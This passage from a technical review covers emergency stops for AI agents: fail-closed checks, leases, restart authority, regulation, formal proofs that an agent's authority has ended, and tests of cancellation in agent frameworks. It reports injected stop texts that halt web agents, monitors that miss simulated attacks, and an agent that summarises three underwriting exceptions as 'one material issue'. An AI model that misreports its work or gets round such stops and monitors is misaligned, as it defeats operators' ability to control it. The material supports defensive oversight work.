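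Those last 300 attempts are the relevant ones for an emergency stop, which has to refuse everything. A filter for dangerous actions would have let the 91 harmless changes through. In separate tests, the kernel also refused an operator's genuine override while the stop was in force. An ordinary approval therefore can't undo a stop, and restarting has to be a separate act.

The researchers state several limits. Their tests cover only the types of attack they chose to include. They assumed, without testing it, that the agent couldn't read the operator's signing key or change the policy program's settings. They measured the kernel's decisions but did not confirm that the changes it allowed took lasting effect. The evidence comes from one self-modifying loop in one application, and outsiders can't reproduce this part of the evaluation from the public code. The researchers also had not yet commissioned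 an outside team to attack a live deployment.

The tests also concern only new requests, not changes that the kernel had already approved when the stop began.

### Stopping an agent with text

Another approach puts text in front of the model and relies on the model to stop. It is for defenders who control only what the agent reads and have no access to its runtime or credentials, such as the owner of a website that somebody else's agent is misusing. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) uses a benchmark called KillBench to measure how well this works.

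The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning websites for vulnerabilities. They placed one of four stop texts in the second web page of each run. The texts were a direct command to halt, a legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws, a text that a search program selected by trial and error (AutoGuard), and a computed string of characters meant to trigger a refusal.

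The main measure is the share of agents that halted as soon as they met the text, before doing anything harmful. It excludes agents that refused before they reached the text. The researchers also tested whether agents could still complete 250 harmless tasks with the text present.

| Stop text | Agents halted (mean across 13 combinations of agent type and model) | Harmless tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
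|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computed string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results depended heavily on the model. The mean rate across the texts was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4. In its best combination, AutoGuard halted 98.1% of agents. Its rate fell to 16.4% for agents whose instructions told them to ignore such text.

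The rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because KillBench ensures that the agent sees the text, while a real agent might never open the page. The researchers ran each combination only once, on models that are no longer the newest. They measured whether agents halted, not how much harm the text prevented.

The direct command and the legal warning also stopped nearly all legitimate work, because they apply to any agent that reads the page. A dispatch switch affects only the agent it belongs to and does not depend on the model interpreting or following an instruction. Stop text on a page may be the only option against someone else's agent, but a company that controls the runtime has no reason to rely on it.

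### When the connection to the control plane fails

A separate control plane introduces the risk that the checks enforcing its settings will lose contact with it. Suppose the purchasing agent's dispatch check loses its connection at 13:59:50, and the operator closes the dispatch switch at 14:00. The check never receives the command, so what it does next depends on how its designers designed it to handle a lost connection.

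A check that **fails closed**, as He and Yu's broker does, blocks the 12 queued tasks until the connection returns. Dobrin and Chmiel apply this rule to single requests and to the agent as a whole. The system treats a request as refused if the kernel gives no valid answer. Disabling the kernel therefore disables the agent, which also won't start without a reachable kernel and halts consequential actions if the connection stays down longer than a set tolerance.

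After repeated failures, the kernel's client library refuses every request for a set period and then lets one trial request through. Dobrin and Chmiel used a checking tool to verify that the function making this decision never permits a request it should refuse, under any of the twelve possible combinations of inputs. The proof doesn't show that the inputs are correct, so the researchers still have to establish that the library recognises an unreachable kernel when the system is overloaded.

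The drawback, again, is an outage whenever the control plane fails. Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that an attacker could cause one by overloading the kernel, and they leave that risk to the company running it. If all of a company's agents share one control plane, a single expired certificate could stop them all. Staff who face frequent outages may also build a bypass around the check and leave the bypass in place afterwards.

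A check that **fails open** lets work continue. The purchasing agent would keep ordering laptops after 14:00, while the operator's display still showed dispatch as "closing". Failing open may be acceptable for price lookups, or for an agent that reorders a clinic's medical supplies. But anyone who can break the connection, including an agent with access to network settings, can defeat the stop.

**A lease** is a compromise between the two. The control plane permits the dispatch check to release work for a short period, and the check must renew that permission before it expires. When the operator closes the switch, the control plane stops granting renewals. If the connection is down, the check can't renew, so the permission expires without any message from the operator.

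Suppose that a lease lasts 60 seconds and the check renews it every 20 seconds. Between 40 and 60 seconds always remain, so an outage shorter than 40 seconds interrupts nothing, provided the check keeps trying to renew. If the last renewal came at 13:59:50, just before the connection failed, the check can release work until 14:00:50. The latest time at which an effect can commit, counted from the operator's command, is

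L + e + d

where L is the length of the lease, e is the largest timing error between the two clocks, and d is the longest time a released call can take to commit. With a 60-second lease, a 1-second timing error and calls that take up to 30 seconds, the limit is 91 seconds. If nothing bounds the length of a call, there is no such limit.

Leases also keep the display accurate during an outage. Once L + e has passed, no valid permission to dispatch remains, so the control plane can show dispatch as closed without a report from the check, though a call released earlier may still be running. If the check failed open, the display would have to show "closing" until the outage ended. When the connection returns, the check should read the current setting before it releases anything.

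Shorter leases stop an agent sooner, but they let brief network faults interrupt its work and generate more renewal traffic. If 1,000 agents each renew every 20 seconds, the control plane handles 50 renewals a second. With 6-second leases that the agents renew every 2 seconds, it handles 500.

A short-lived access token can serve as a lease. The purchasing agent's token has 45 minutes left, which is far too long for an emergency. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* puts a time limit on each delegation in a chain, so a subagent's authority expires even if nobody can contact the subagent. Leases could also apply to hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorization, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The think tank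 noted that existing versions would need better protection against tampering.

A company can choose differently for different actions. The purchasing agent's price lookups might fail open, its orders might run on a 60-second lease, and its payments might fail closed at once. The company has to make these decisions before an outage. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to assess how failures of their agents might affect operations.

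### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. It is less obvious who should be able to stop an agent that comes inside purchased software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should have the button. For the purchasing agent, the customer should be able to close all four switches without the vendor, because the customer's money is at risk and the vendor's staff may not answer at night.

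One person should be enough to stop an agent. Suppose four people are on call and each has an 80% chance of responding within five minutes, independently of the others. The chance that nobody responds in that time is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a stop needed two people, it would fail whenever fewer than two responded, and the chance of that is 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or 2.72%, which is 17 times as high.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI adopted a procedure in which an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reports. That could be too slow for the purchasing agent, because all 12 queued tasks might run between an alarm at 14:00 and a pause at 14:30. OpenAI says its goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

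People also need to be able to stop an agent when no alarm has sounded, because monitors miss problems. Axios describes tests in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. For half of the attacks, it missed all ten chances, and it caught only 8 attacks every time.

Restarting should need more approval than stopping. The operator can reverse a mistaken stop, usually with only some delay, but a mistaken restart can let the same harm resume with the same tasks still in the queue. The person who stops an agent often has seconds to decide and little information, while a restart can wait until someone has found the cause and accounted for the in-flight work. A company could require two approvals for a restart, one of them from someone who doesn't run the agent. There is less reason to delay a restart when the stop itself does harm, as it would at the clinic,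 so the company would need approvers who are available quickly.

Someone who can press the restart button may not have the authority to decide on a restart. In another insurance example from Bhadane and colleagues, a junior underwriter has access to the approval tool, but the rules require a senior signature for a property insured at $8.2 million. The agent also summarizes three recorded exceptions to the underwriting guidelines as "one material issue", and the junior underwriter relies on that summary to approve the policy. Both mistakes could happen in a restart. The approver needs the right authority and should read the record of each in-flight item instead of the agent's summary.

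A restart approval can also become outdated. Suppose two managers approve a restart at 16:00 because the records show that all 23 in-flight items are accounted for. At 16:10, the other company reports that one of the delegated jobs is still running. The managers need to decide again because the reason for their approval no longer holds.

Software doesn't always support joint approval. In Dobrin and Chmiel's system, one person with the operator's key can authorize a harmful policy. Others could detect the misuse afterwards, but the researchers' scheme for requiring several people to sign is only a prototype.

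The log should record who gave each command, on what authority and when, and when each check confirmed the new setting. For a restart, it should also record what information the approvers had. The kernel's log requires a signature from a key the kernel doesn't hold, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can't produce a valid false record. The kernel logs every action it allows, but an emergency stop should also log refusals, because a series of refused orders after 14:00 would mean something is still trying to buy laptops.

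### What official texts require

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised or intended. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. That may mean cutting the agent's network access and its link to the model, as well as ending the process.

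The advice also covers much of the separation described above. Turner reports that the NCSC wants named people or groups to be responsible for higher-risk agents, credentials to be as short-lived as is workable, and logs to be unalterable where possible. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy could add credentials to requests so the agent never sees them, much as the action connector does.

None of this is binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance. Its measures affect more than the agent's process, but they don't stop all work already in progress. Cutting the purchasing agent's network access would not stop the 3 payments or the 2 delegated jobs, and it could prevent the operator from cancelling those jobs if the cancellation had to use the same connection.

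Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act sets a binding rule for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The safe-state requirement could be read to cover half-finished work, but the article doesn't expressly require anyone to cancel requests that other systems have accepted. An agent that buys office laptops would probably not count as high-risk.

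US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face incident. IT Brew reports that the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button" for shutting AI systems down. As IT Brew describes them, both bills concern halting the AI system itself. *AI Incident Response*, from the US standards agency NIST, outlines future work, beginning with updated practices for responding to attacks on AI.

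Financial regulation has the clearest rule on work already submitted. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

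The rule covers orders that haven't yet reached their commit point. Once a trade has executed, the firm can only compensate, for example by making the opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers. Trading venues also suit this kind of stop unusually well because they record every open order and accept cancellations electronically, while the purchasing agent's suppliers may do neither. The company could ask for similar terms in its contracts, requiring suppliers to label each order with the agent that placed it and to cancel any unshipped order on request.

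## Formal proofs of when an agent's authority has ended

After an operator closes all four switches, someone has to decide when the stop is complete. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, described earlier, the operator cancels the work, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a queued message can still lead a remote worker to turn a reservation into an effect. For the purchasing agent, the reservation might be 20 laptops a supplier is holding, and the effect would be the order for them.

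Shutting down everything the agent started would also be a mistake, because the remote worker in the counterexample has a second, independent source of authority. Stopping the worker would destroy valid work, but leaving it unchanged would let it keep using the authority the operator withdrew. A proof of quiescence therefore has to rule out every further effect under the withdrawn authority without disturbing other work.

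### Idle processes and messages in transit

Computer scientists solved a simpler version of this problem, called termination detection, in the 1980s. In this version, several processes work together by sending each other messages. Each is either active or passive, and a passive process does nothing until a message makes it active again. *A sound spatio-temporal Hoare logic for the verification of structured interactive programs* (2008) explains that checking whether every process has finished isn't enough, because a message in transit may restart one. For example, if process A sends a message to a passive process B and then becomes passive itself, both will report that they are passive until the message arrives, even though the work isn't over.

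Dijkstra and Scholten published a solution in 1980 for work that starts from one process. *Patch Graph Rewriting (Extended Version)* (2020) describes their algorithm, which builds a tree of active processes rooted at the starting process. Each process counts the unacknowledged messages it has sent. A process outside the tree joins when it receives a message. It leaves when its work is done and its count is zero, and only then acknowledges that message. A process already in the tree acknowledges new messages at once. When the starting process has finished and its count reaches zero, no message is in transit and every other process has left the tree.

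Mattern's 1987 algorithms count messages instead, and also work when messages arrive out of order. *Scalable Termination Detection for Distributed Actor Systems* (2020) notes that global counts of messages sent and received are enough to detect termination. According to *System Description for a Scalable, Fault-Tolerant, Distributed Garbage Collector*, any termination detection algorithm must, in the worst case, send at least as many control messages as the work itself sends.

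*A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (2026) states the two properties every termination detection algorithm needs. Safety means that when the algorithm announces termination, the work has ended. Liveness means that if the work has ended, the algorithm eventually announces it. Zhu and Wang prove a counterpart of each property for an agent's authority.

Checking whether processes are running does not show whether an agent's authority has ended. A process may stay busy for another customer after the purchasing agent's authority has ended, and a timer or reservation can still produce an order when every process is idle. Zhu and Wang therefore track the authority behind each piece of work and block it at the systems that perform effects, which they call sinks.

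### The cut that retires an epoch

A root is an original source of authority, such as the purchasing department's grant to the purchasing agent. Each root has a numbered epoch that, like He and Yu's revocation counter, only increases. Each permission identifies its root, its epoch and the exact grant it came from, so a permission from epoch 7 can't be accepted as one from epoch 8.

When the operator stops the agent at 14:00, a ledger (a permanent record outside the agent's control) retires epoch 7, moves the root to epoch 8 and marks the root as draining, all in one indivisible step called the root cut. Moving to epoch 8 doesn't give anyone authority, because authority requires a new grant.

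The same step freezes two lists. The first, the manifest, names every runtime, outside service, sink and type of connection that work under the retired authority can reach. The second contains every handoff between endpoints (runtimes or services in the manifest) that the retired authority supported before the cut.

After the cut, nobody can issue, delegate, renew or enlarge a permission under epoch 7. For example, a subagent can't pass its authority to a new subagent at 14:01. But the cut doesn't block existing permissions, so a queued job that holds one can still place an order with a supplier unless a fence blocks the permission.

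### The interval between the cut and the fences

Each sink has to verify the cut and then install its own fence. The company, the supplier and the bank keep separate records, and no single transaction covers all of them, so the fences take effect later than the cut and at different times.

Suppose the company's order database installs its fence at 14:00:01 and the supplier's system installs its own at 14:00:40. At 14:00:20, a queued job orders a laptop from the supplier under epoch 7, and the supplier accepts. The protocol permits this, but the supplier must later account for the order with a signed receipt.

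The receipt depends on the sequence of events in the supplier's log, since clocks at different companies may not match. If the acceptance is entry 812 and the fence is entry 815, the supplier accepted the order before the fence. The supplier refuses any later request under epoch 7. It issues the receipt only after the fence is in place, because the receipt has to record the positions of both entries. The receipt also identifies the cut, the operation, the effect and the authority used, so nobody can use it to cover a second order. The supplier also has to show that the accepted order can't lead to any further effect under the old authority.

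Effects that a sink had accepted but not yet closed at the cut, such as the purchasing agent's 3 payments, also need receipts. Orders that the supplier had already closed don't need them, so nobody has to review the agent's whole history.

The downstream switch therefore stays at "closing" until the last sink has confirmed its fence.

### Matching handoffs by identity

A handoff can go untracked after the sender has finished with it and before the receiver has recorded it. Zhu and Wang give each handoff a unique identifier called a channel token, which isn't a credential and grants no access. The sender records the handoff once, and the receiver then records exactly one outcome for it: the receiver accepted it as a specific piece of work, the receiver's fence rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces. If the receiver accepted the work, it becomes responsible for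 reporting what happened to that work.

Five of the purchasing agent's handoffs matter at 14:00: three payments (P1, P2 and P3) sent to the bank and two jobs (J1 and J2) sent to the other company. Two possible sets of records follow, assuming that both organisations take part in the protocol.

| Handoff | Recorded end, case A | Recorded end, case B |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Bank accepted it | Bank accepted it |
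| P2 | Bank accepted it | Bank accepted it twice, as two payments |
| P3 | Bank accepted it | Bank accepted it |
| J1 | Other company accepted it | Other company accepted it |
| J2 | None | None |
| Number of recorded ends | 4 | 5 |

In case A, four of the five handoffs have a recorded end. A count would show that one end is missing, but only the identifiers show that it is J2's. In case B, the connection to the bank delivered P2 twice and lost the message about J2. There are now five sends and five ends, so the counts match even though the company has paid one invoice twice and nobody knows what happened to J2.

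Comparing the identifiers reveals both errors:

- sent: {P1, P2, P3, J1, J2}
- ended: {P1, P2, P2, P3, J1}

The protocol requires the recorded sends, the frozen list and the recorded ends to contain exactly the same identifiers, each appearing once in each set. Counting works in classical termination detection when the connections neither lose nor duplicate messages, but a company can't assume that its suppliers' systems meet that condition.

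If the bank sends the same acknowledgement of P2 twice because of a network fault, the protocol treats the two copies as one. But if a handoff has two different ends on record, someone has to investigate the conflict. The frozen list also prevents a sender from covering up an unexplained order by adding a handoff after the cut.

### Signed reports and three verdicts

Each endpoint signs a report, called a leaf certificate, that identifies the cut and the manifest. It gives evidence of the endpoint's fence, receipts, sends, recorded ends and the result of a scan for remaining work, and it states anything the endpoint couldn't establish. The scan must begin after the fence is in place. Each report covers events up to a stated position in the endpoint's log, so a later event can't fill a gap in a report already signed.

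A separate verifier combines the reports, in whatever order they arrive, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- **Quiescent:** every endpoint in the manifest has reported fully, every fence is in place, the handoffs match, and all work under the old authority has ended, has a receipt or has moved to another valid authority.
- **Not quiescent:** there is verified evidence of a problem, such as a job still running or an order that a sink accepted after its fence.
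- **Indeterminate:** there is no such evidence, but some of the required information is missing, out of date or contradictory.

If the other company's scan is complete and J2 still has no recorded end, the verdict is "not quiescent". If the other company hasn't reported, and nothing else is known to be wrong, the verdict is "indeterminate". If there is both a known problem and a missing report, the verdict is "not quiescent", so the operator still sees the problem.

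Waiting longer never changes either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". The operator would see the same hour of silence from the other company whether J2 had finished or was waiting to start at midnight. A deadline helps only if the receiving system enforces it, for example by refusing any order whose permission expired at 15:00. The verifier then also has to allow for clock error, as with a lease. If the operator just stops waiting at 15:00, the job can still run.

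When the verdict is "quiescent", the verifier issues a signed certificate. If asked again, it returns the same certificate, and it refuses to issue a second one for the same cut based on different evidence. If the company changes the manifest, it needs a new cut and new reports.

If one endpoint never recovers, the company may never get a certificate, even if all the work has ended. Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol eventually reaches "quiescent" only if, among other conditions, every required endpoint eventually responds and the remaining work is finite. Their safety result doesn't need those conditions, so an outage that delays a certificate can't cause a false one.

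### Shared work and a second authority

Suppose the purchasing agent and the company's invoicing system both use an agent that checks suppliers' company records. Call the purchasing authority A and the invoicing authority B. For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang record each set of authorities that is just enough to permit it, and the set it is using. If either authority is enough for a supplier check, the sets are {A} and {B}. If a check needs both, the only set is {A, B}, and retiring A ends that check.

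A check that started under A can continue under B only through a rebind, an indivisible step in which the system makes a new authorization decision under B and records B in place of A. The remaining operation and its permitted effects must stay the same, so a supplier check can't turn into a purchase. Any job the check has started needs its own rebind unless the same step covers it. Without these rules, the checking agent could keep using A's authority merely because B also allows the agent to exist.

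Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, address a narrower problem, which is to work out who loses authority when someone withdraws a single delegation. They represent agents and delegations as a graph G, in which each delegation is an arrow, or edge, from one agent to another. If reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted root by at least one valid chain of delegations, then withdrawing edge e should affect exactly this set:

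T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

In words, these are the agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. Suppose a root delegates to agents A and B, both delegate to C, and C delegates to D. If A withdraws its delegation to C, no agent loses authority, because C and D still have a valid chain through B. A rule that revokes C and everything below it would stop both agents unnecessarily. The opposite error occurs when a company revokes only the agents in its own records and misses one at another company that depends on the same withdrawn delegation.

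Liu and colleagues compared these rules on records from 500 runs of agent workflows, 20 for each of 25 combinations of workflow and input. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid source of authority, VERA's rule kept the agent working, while the rule that revokes everything below the withdrawn edge stopped it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, that second rule affected exactly the right agents only 35.7% of the time, and the rule limited to one company's records did so 49.0% of the time. Because the researchers chose the workflows, the figures are evidence that the errors happen but don't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

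VERA also shows why an emergency stop should withdraw related delegations together. In the example above, withdrawing only A's or only B's delegation to C cuts off no agent, but withdrawing both cuts off C and D. A system that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results would revoke no agents. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

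VERA assumes that any one valid chain is enough, so its formula doesn't fit work that needs two authorities at once. It also doesn't cover how notice of a withdrawal reaches the systems that need it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists state coordination as a key dependency of mechanisms that track delegation graphs. VERA can establish that the other company's agent has lost the purchasing agent's authority, but it doesn't address what happened to J2, which the other company's agent had already accepted.

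Moon Lee's Bounded Agent Closure (2026) is a framework for checking evidence that a shutdown is complete. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the framework sorts that evidence into four areas (authority, execution, commitment and operational state) and checks it against a stated definition of closure. For the purchasing agent, those areas might cover the revoked token, the running tool calls, the payments and the saved schedules. Lee's framework only checks evidence submitted to it, while Zhu and Wang's protocol also performs the cut, installs the fences and collects the reports. Lee's framework could therefore be used to check what the protocol produces.

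### A correct proof that ends too early

A fence works only if it acts at the commit point. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows how easily a formal model can stop before that point. An early version of its model of Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages on several servers called brokers, treated a revocation as complete once every broker had deleted the relevant access rule. Santos-Grueiro paused a write request just after it passed its permission check, waited until every broker had applied the deletion, and then let the request continue. The request still wrote its data. The model was right about the access rules, but it did not follow requests past the permission check to the write.

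The repair added a gate that refuses new requests under the revoked authority and reports completion only after earlier requests have finished. It closed the gap in a test installation without blocking unrelated requests, but the result covers only one type of write and a fixed set of brokers. NATS, another messaging system, has a similar gap. It can report no stored or pending messages while a program that has already received a message can still publish a result. An empty queue at 14:00 is therefore weak evidence that the purchasing agent's 12 tasks have stopped.

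Santos-Grueiro also distinguishes between stopping all work and stopping only unacceptable effects. Suppose a company approves one version of some code for an agent to merge on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent's tool can't tie the merge to that version, so if someone changes the code after the last check, the agent may merge the wrong version. GitHub's own interface can block the merge if the version has changed. With that condition in place, the merge could safely continue after the agent's authority is revoked, because only the approved version can be merged.

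Santos-Grueiro calls this state effect closure. It is less disruptive than stopping everything, but the company has to define in advance which effects are acceptable, and after an emergency an operator may no longer trust that definition. Zhu and Wang's fence is stricter because it refuses every new request under the retired authority, including harmless ones.

### What the safety proof assumes

The core of Zhu and Wang's safety proof is an argument by contradiction. Suppose that the verifier has issued a certificate and a sink later accepts a new effect under the retired authority. That sink must be in the manifest, so it already has a fence. The fence permanently blocks such effects, so the sink can't have accepted this one. The cut prevents the old authority from creating new permissions to bypass the fence, and every handoff has a recorded end, so a forgotten handoff can't bypass it either.

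The argument depends on nine assumptions, including that nobody can forge a signature, records survive a crash, each piece of work correctly records the authority it uses, and each sink's fence works as reported. The hardest to meet in practice are complete mediation and a complete manifest, one that lists every relevant endpoint. The verifier can check that each listed endpoint has reported, but it can't discover an unlisted one.

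Suppose the purchasing agent's 14:30 retry uses an old ordering interface that has no fence at the supplier. If the manifest omits that interface, the verifier may issue a certificate at 14:20 even though every listed endpoint reports truthfully, and the retry then places an order ten minutes later. If the manifest includes the interface, the missing fence leaves the verdict at "indeterminate", and someone can disable the retry. An omission from the manifest is therefore more dangerous than a listed supplier that doesn't cooperate. A company can look for omissions by checking its bank statements, suppliers' invoices and network logs for payments or orders that used a route missing from the manifest.

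The software that accompanies the proof passed its own 17-case test suite, but the tests involved no outside provider. A company would still have to confirm that each of its providers can supply the required fences, receipts and reports.

### Endpoints that report nothing

Some outside systems can't give the verifier the evidence it needs, and Zhu and Wang prove that better design elsewhere can't make up for this. An unresponsive supplier might have nothing left to do, or it might hold a delayed message that will place an order tomorrow. If every other endpoint reports exactly the same thing in both cases, the verifier receives identical evidence and must treat them alike. Declaring the authority quiescent would be wrong in the second case, but never declaring it would withhold a correct certificate in the first. Zhu and Wang's protocol withholds the certificate and returns "indeterminate".

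For example, a company that orders from a supplier by e-mail can't place a fence in the supplier's inbox or list the orders waiting there. It could route all outgoing orders through its own gateway and put a fence there, which would stop new orders and leave uncertainty only about the e-mails already sent. A telephone call to the supplier might settle those in practice, but the protocol would accept the answer only if it came in a form the company had already approved as reliable evidence.

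The company still has to decide what to do with an "indeterminate" verdict. It could keep the agent stopped, ask the bank to watch for payments to that supplier and assign someone to follow up. It should not relabel the verdict as "quiescent" because the rest of the evidence looks good. If the same few suppliers make nearly every stop "indeterminate", staff may start to ignore the verdict. The company should therefore ask those suppliers first for order lists and cancellation receipts.

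### What quiescence leaves out

A certificate covers only authority that comes from one root. If the purchasing agent also held a separate grant from the travel department, that authority would need its own cut.

The certificate also doesn't mean that the company's business is in order. An employee may still need the laptop that a cancelled task would have bought, and a supplier may be waiting for instructions about a half-completed order. Finishing that work requires new authority and a new decision.

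Quiescence also does not undo anything. The 3 payments can settle after the verifier issues the certificate, which remains correct as long as the bank accepted them before its fence and supplied a receipt for each. The same applies to an order placed between the cut and the supplier's fence. Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate task with its own authorization, which fits the recovery credential described earlier.

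Nobody can compensate for some effects, such as a confidential e-mail that reached the wrong supplier at 13:55. In such a case, the certificate can confirm only that nobody can use the old authority to send another.

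## Controlled experiments on stopping agents

A proof that an agent's authority has ended assumes that each fence works as reported. Three preprints from 2026 tested what happens when someone stops software while it is running. Khan tested the stop controls in popular agent frameworks, which are software libraries for building agents. Zhu and Wang applied three kinds of stop to the same scheduled effect. *Airlock* tried to stop only the agents that a faulty output had reached, and some of its tests used real lamps.

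### Cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

Each of Khan's tests, or probes, is a very small program that runs one workflow in one framework, starts a tool, uses one stop control and records when the tool's effect happens. The effect is a line the tool writes to a log at its commit point. The probes use no language model, because the stop controls belong to the framework and a model would only add randomness. Khan fixed in advance what would count as a failure, so each probe gives a yes-or-no result. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

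In the cancellation probe, the caller cancels a run while a tool is working. The framework fails if the tool then produces a late effect. The timeout probe works the same way, with a deadline in place of the cancellation.

| Framework | Cancellation, tool on a worker thread | Cancellation, asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
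| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | No late effect | No late effect with asynchronous tools; refuses to set a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Effect lands, and only then does the caller learn of the timeout |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Not applicable | Late effect | Late effect |

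All five Python frameworks let a late effect through when the tool ran on a worker thread. A thread is a sequence of instructions that runs alongside the main program. Frameworks run blocking tools on one so that the whole program doesn't stop while a tool waits, for example, for a supplier's server to answer. Cancellation reaches the code waiting for the thread but not the thread itself, so the caller receives the cancellation while the thread continues and places the order.

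Asynchronous tools did better in Python. They return control to the program whenever they have to wait, and the program can then deliver the cancellation. Khan tested such tools in three frameworks and found no late effects. Cancellation failed in LangGraph.js, which runs on Node, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser. LangGraph.js acknowledged the request to abort, but the tool's effect still occurred, because JavaScript represents unfinished work as a "promise", which a program can't interrupt from outside.

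Whether a cancel button works can therefore depend on a detail the operator never sees. If a programmer replaces the purchasing agent's asynchronous ordering tool with a blocking one, the button no longer prevents a late order. Of the 5 tool calls running at 14:00, the operator should assume any on a worker thread is still running until it returns a result.

The frameworks differed more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan set a deadline with the programming language's own functions, and the effects still occurred after it passed. CrewAI has a time limit but reports the timeout only after the overdue work finishes, so the caller waits past the deadline and then receives an error for an action that succeeded. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a timeout on a blocking tool, so the programmer discovers the problem while building the agent.

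### Temporal with and without heartbeats

Companies that need long-running jobs to finish reliably often use a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a job can resume after a crash. Khan ran similar probes on Temporal, a widely used one, with automatic retries turned off so that they couldn't produce extra effects.

Temporal calls a unit of work, such as a tool call, an activity. An activity can detect a cancellation only by sending heartbeats, short messages reporting that it is still working. A blocking activity that sent no heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same activity sent heartbeats, it detected the cancellation and committed nothing. An activity that ran past its deadline also committed its effect after the caller had seen the timeout. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour, so Khan does not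 treat it as a violation of Temporal's guarantees.

Heartbeats shorten the delay but don't remove it. An activity that sends one every ten seconds could still place an order before the next. The programmer also has to add heartbeats to each activity, and any activity without them won't respond to cancellations.

Temporal was more reliable at resuming work. Khan had an activity commit an effect before a pause, then shut down the program running it and made a new copy replay the whole history. The effect still happened only once. LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, repeated the effect because it restarts an interrupted step from the beginning. If one step of the purchasing agent placed an order and then asked a manager to approve the payment, LangGraph would place a second order once the manager approved. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI SDK did not repeat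 the effect because they kept the completed work.

### Effects that run while a person decides

An approval gate pauses an agent before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. In all five frameworks that have one, the gate paused only its own branch of the work. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was deciding, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. CrewAI, the sixth framework, offers review only after a tool has run.

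Khan also generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph, each with one approval gate and three to eight steps. LangGraph runs parallel steps in rounds. All 577 effects in the same round as the gate happened during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects due in later rounds did, and neither did any of the 363 effects that depended on the gate's outcome. Nobody can react in time to stop the effects in the gate's round, because they finish before LangGraph returns control to the caller.

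Probes show what can happen but not how often. Khan measured the frequency with live models, though only for the approval gate. An effect got through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, which used four models and three tasks chosen because they tended to trigger the problem. On ordinary customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an outside benchmark, the models mostly acted one step at a time. None of the 71 groups of tool calls that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions together in 9 of its 52 groups. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may group their calls differently.

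The only evidence about cancellations and timeouts in ordinary use is a set of public bug reports. Khan searched the frameworks' issue trackers and found 13 reports that directly described a failed stop control, 2 of which concerned cancellation. In one, a LlamaIndex program ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. These reports can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many cancellations worked.

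### SoundGate

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every effect must pass through. A short piece of code around each tool, the wrapper, asks SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. The request identifies the run and the effect, and states whether the effect needs approval. The tool acts only if SoundGate releases the effect, under four rules:

- SoundGate holds an effect that needs approval until someone decides.
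- A rejected effect stays rejected, even if the agent submits it again.
- SoundGate releases each effect only once, so a repeated step can't repeat its effect.
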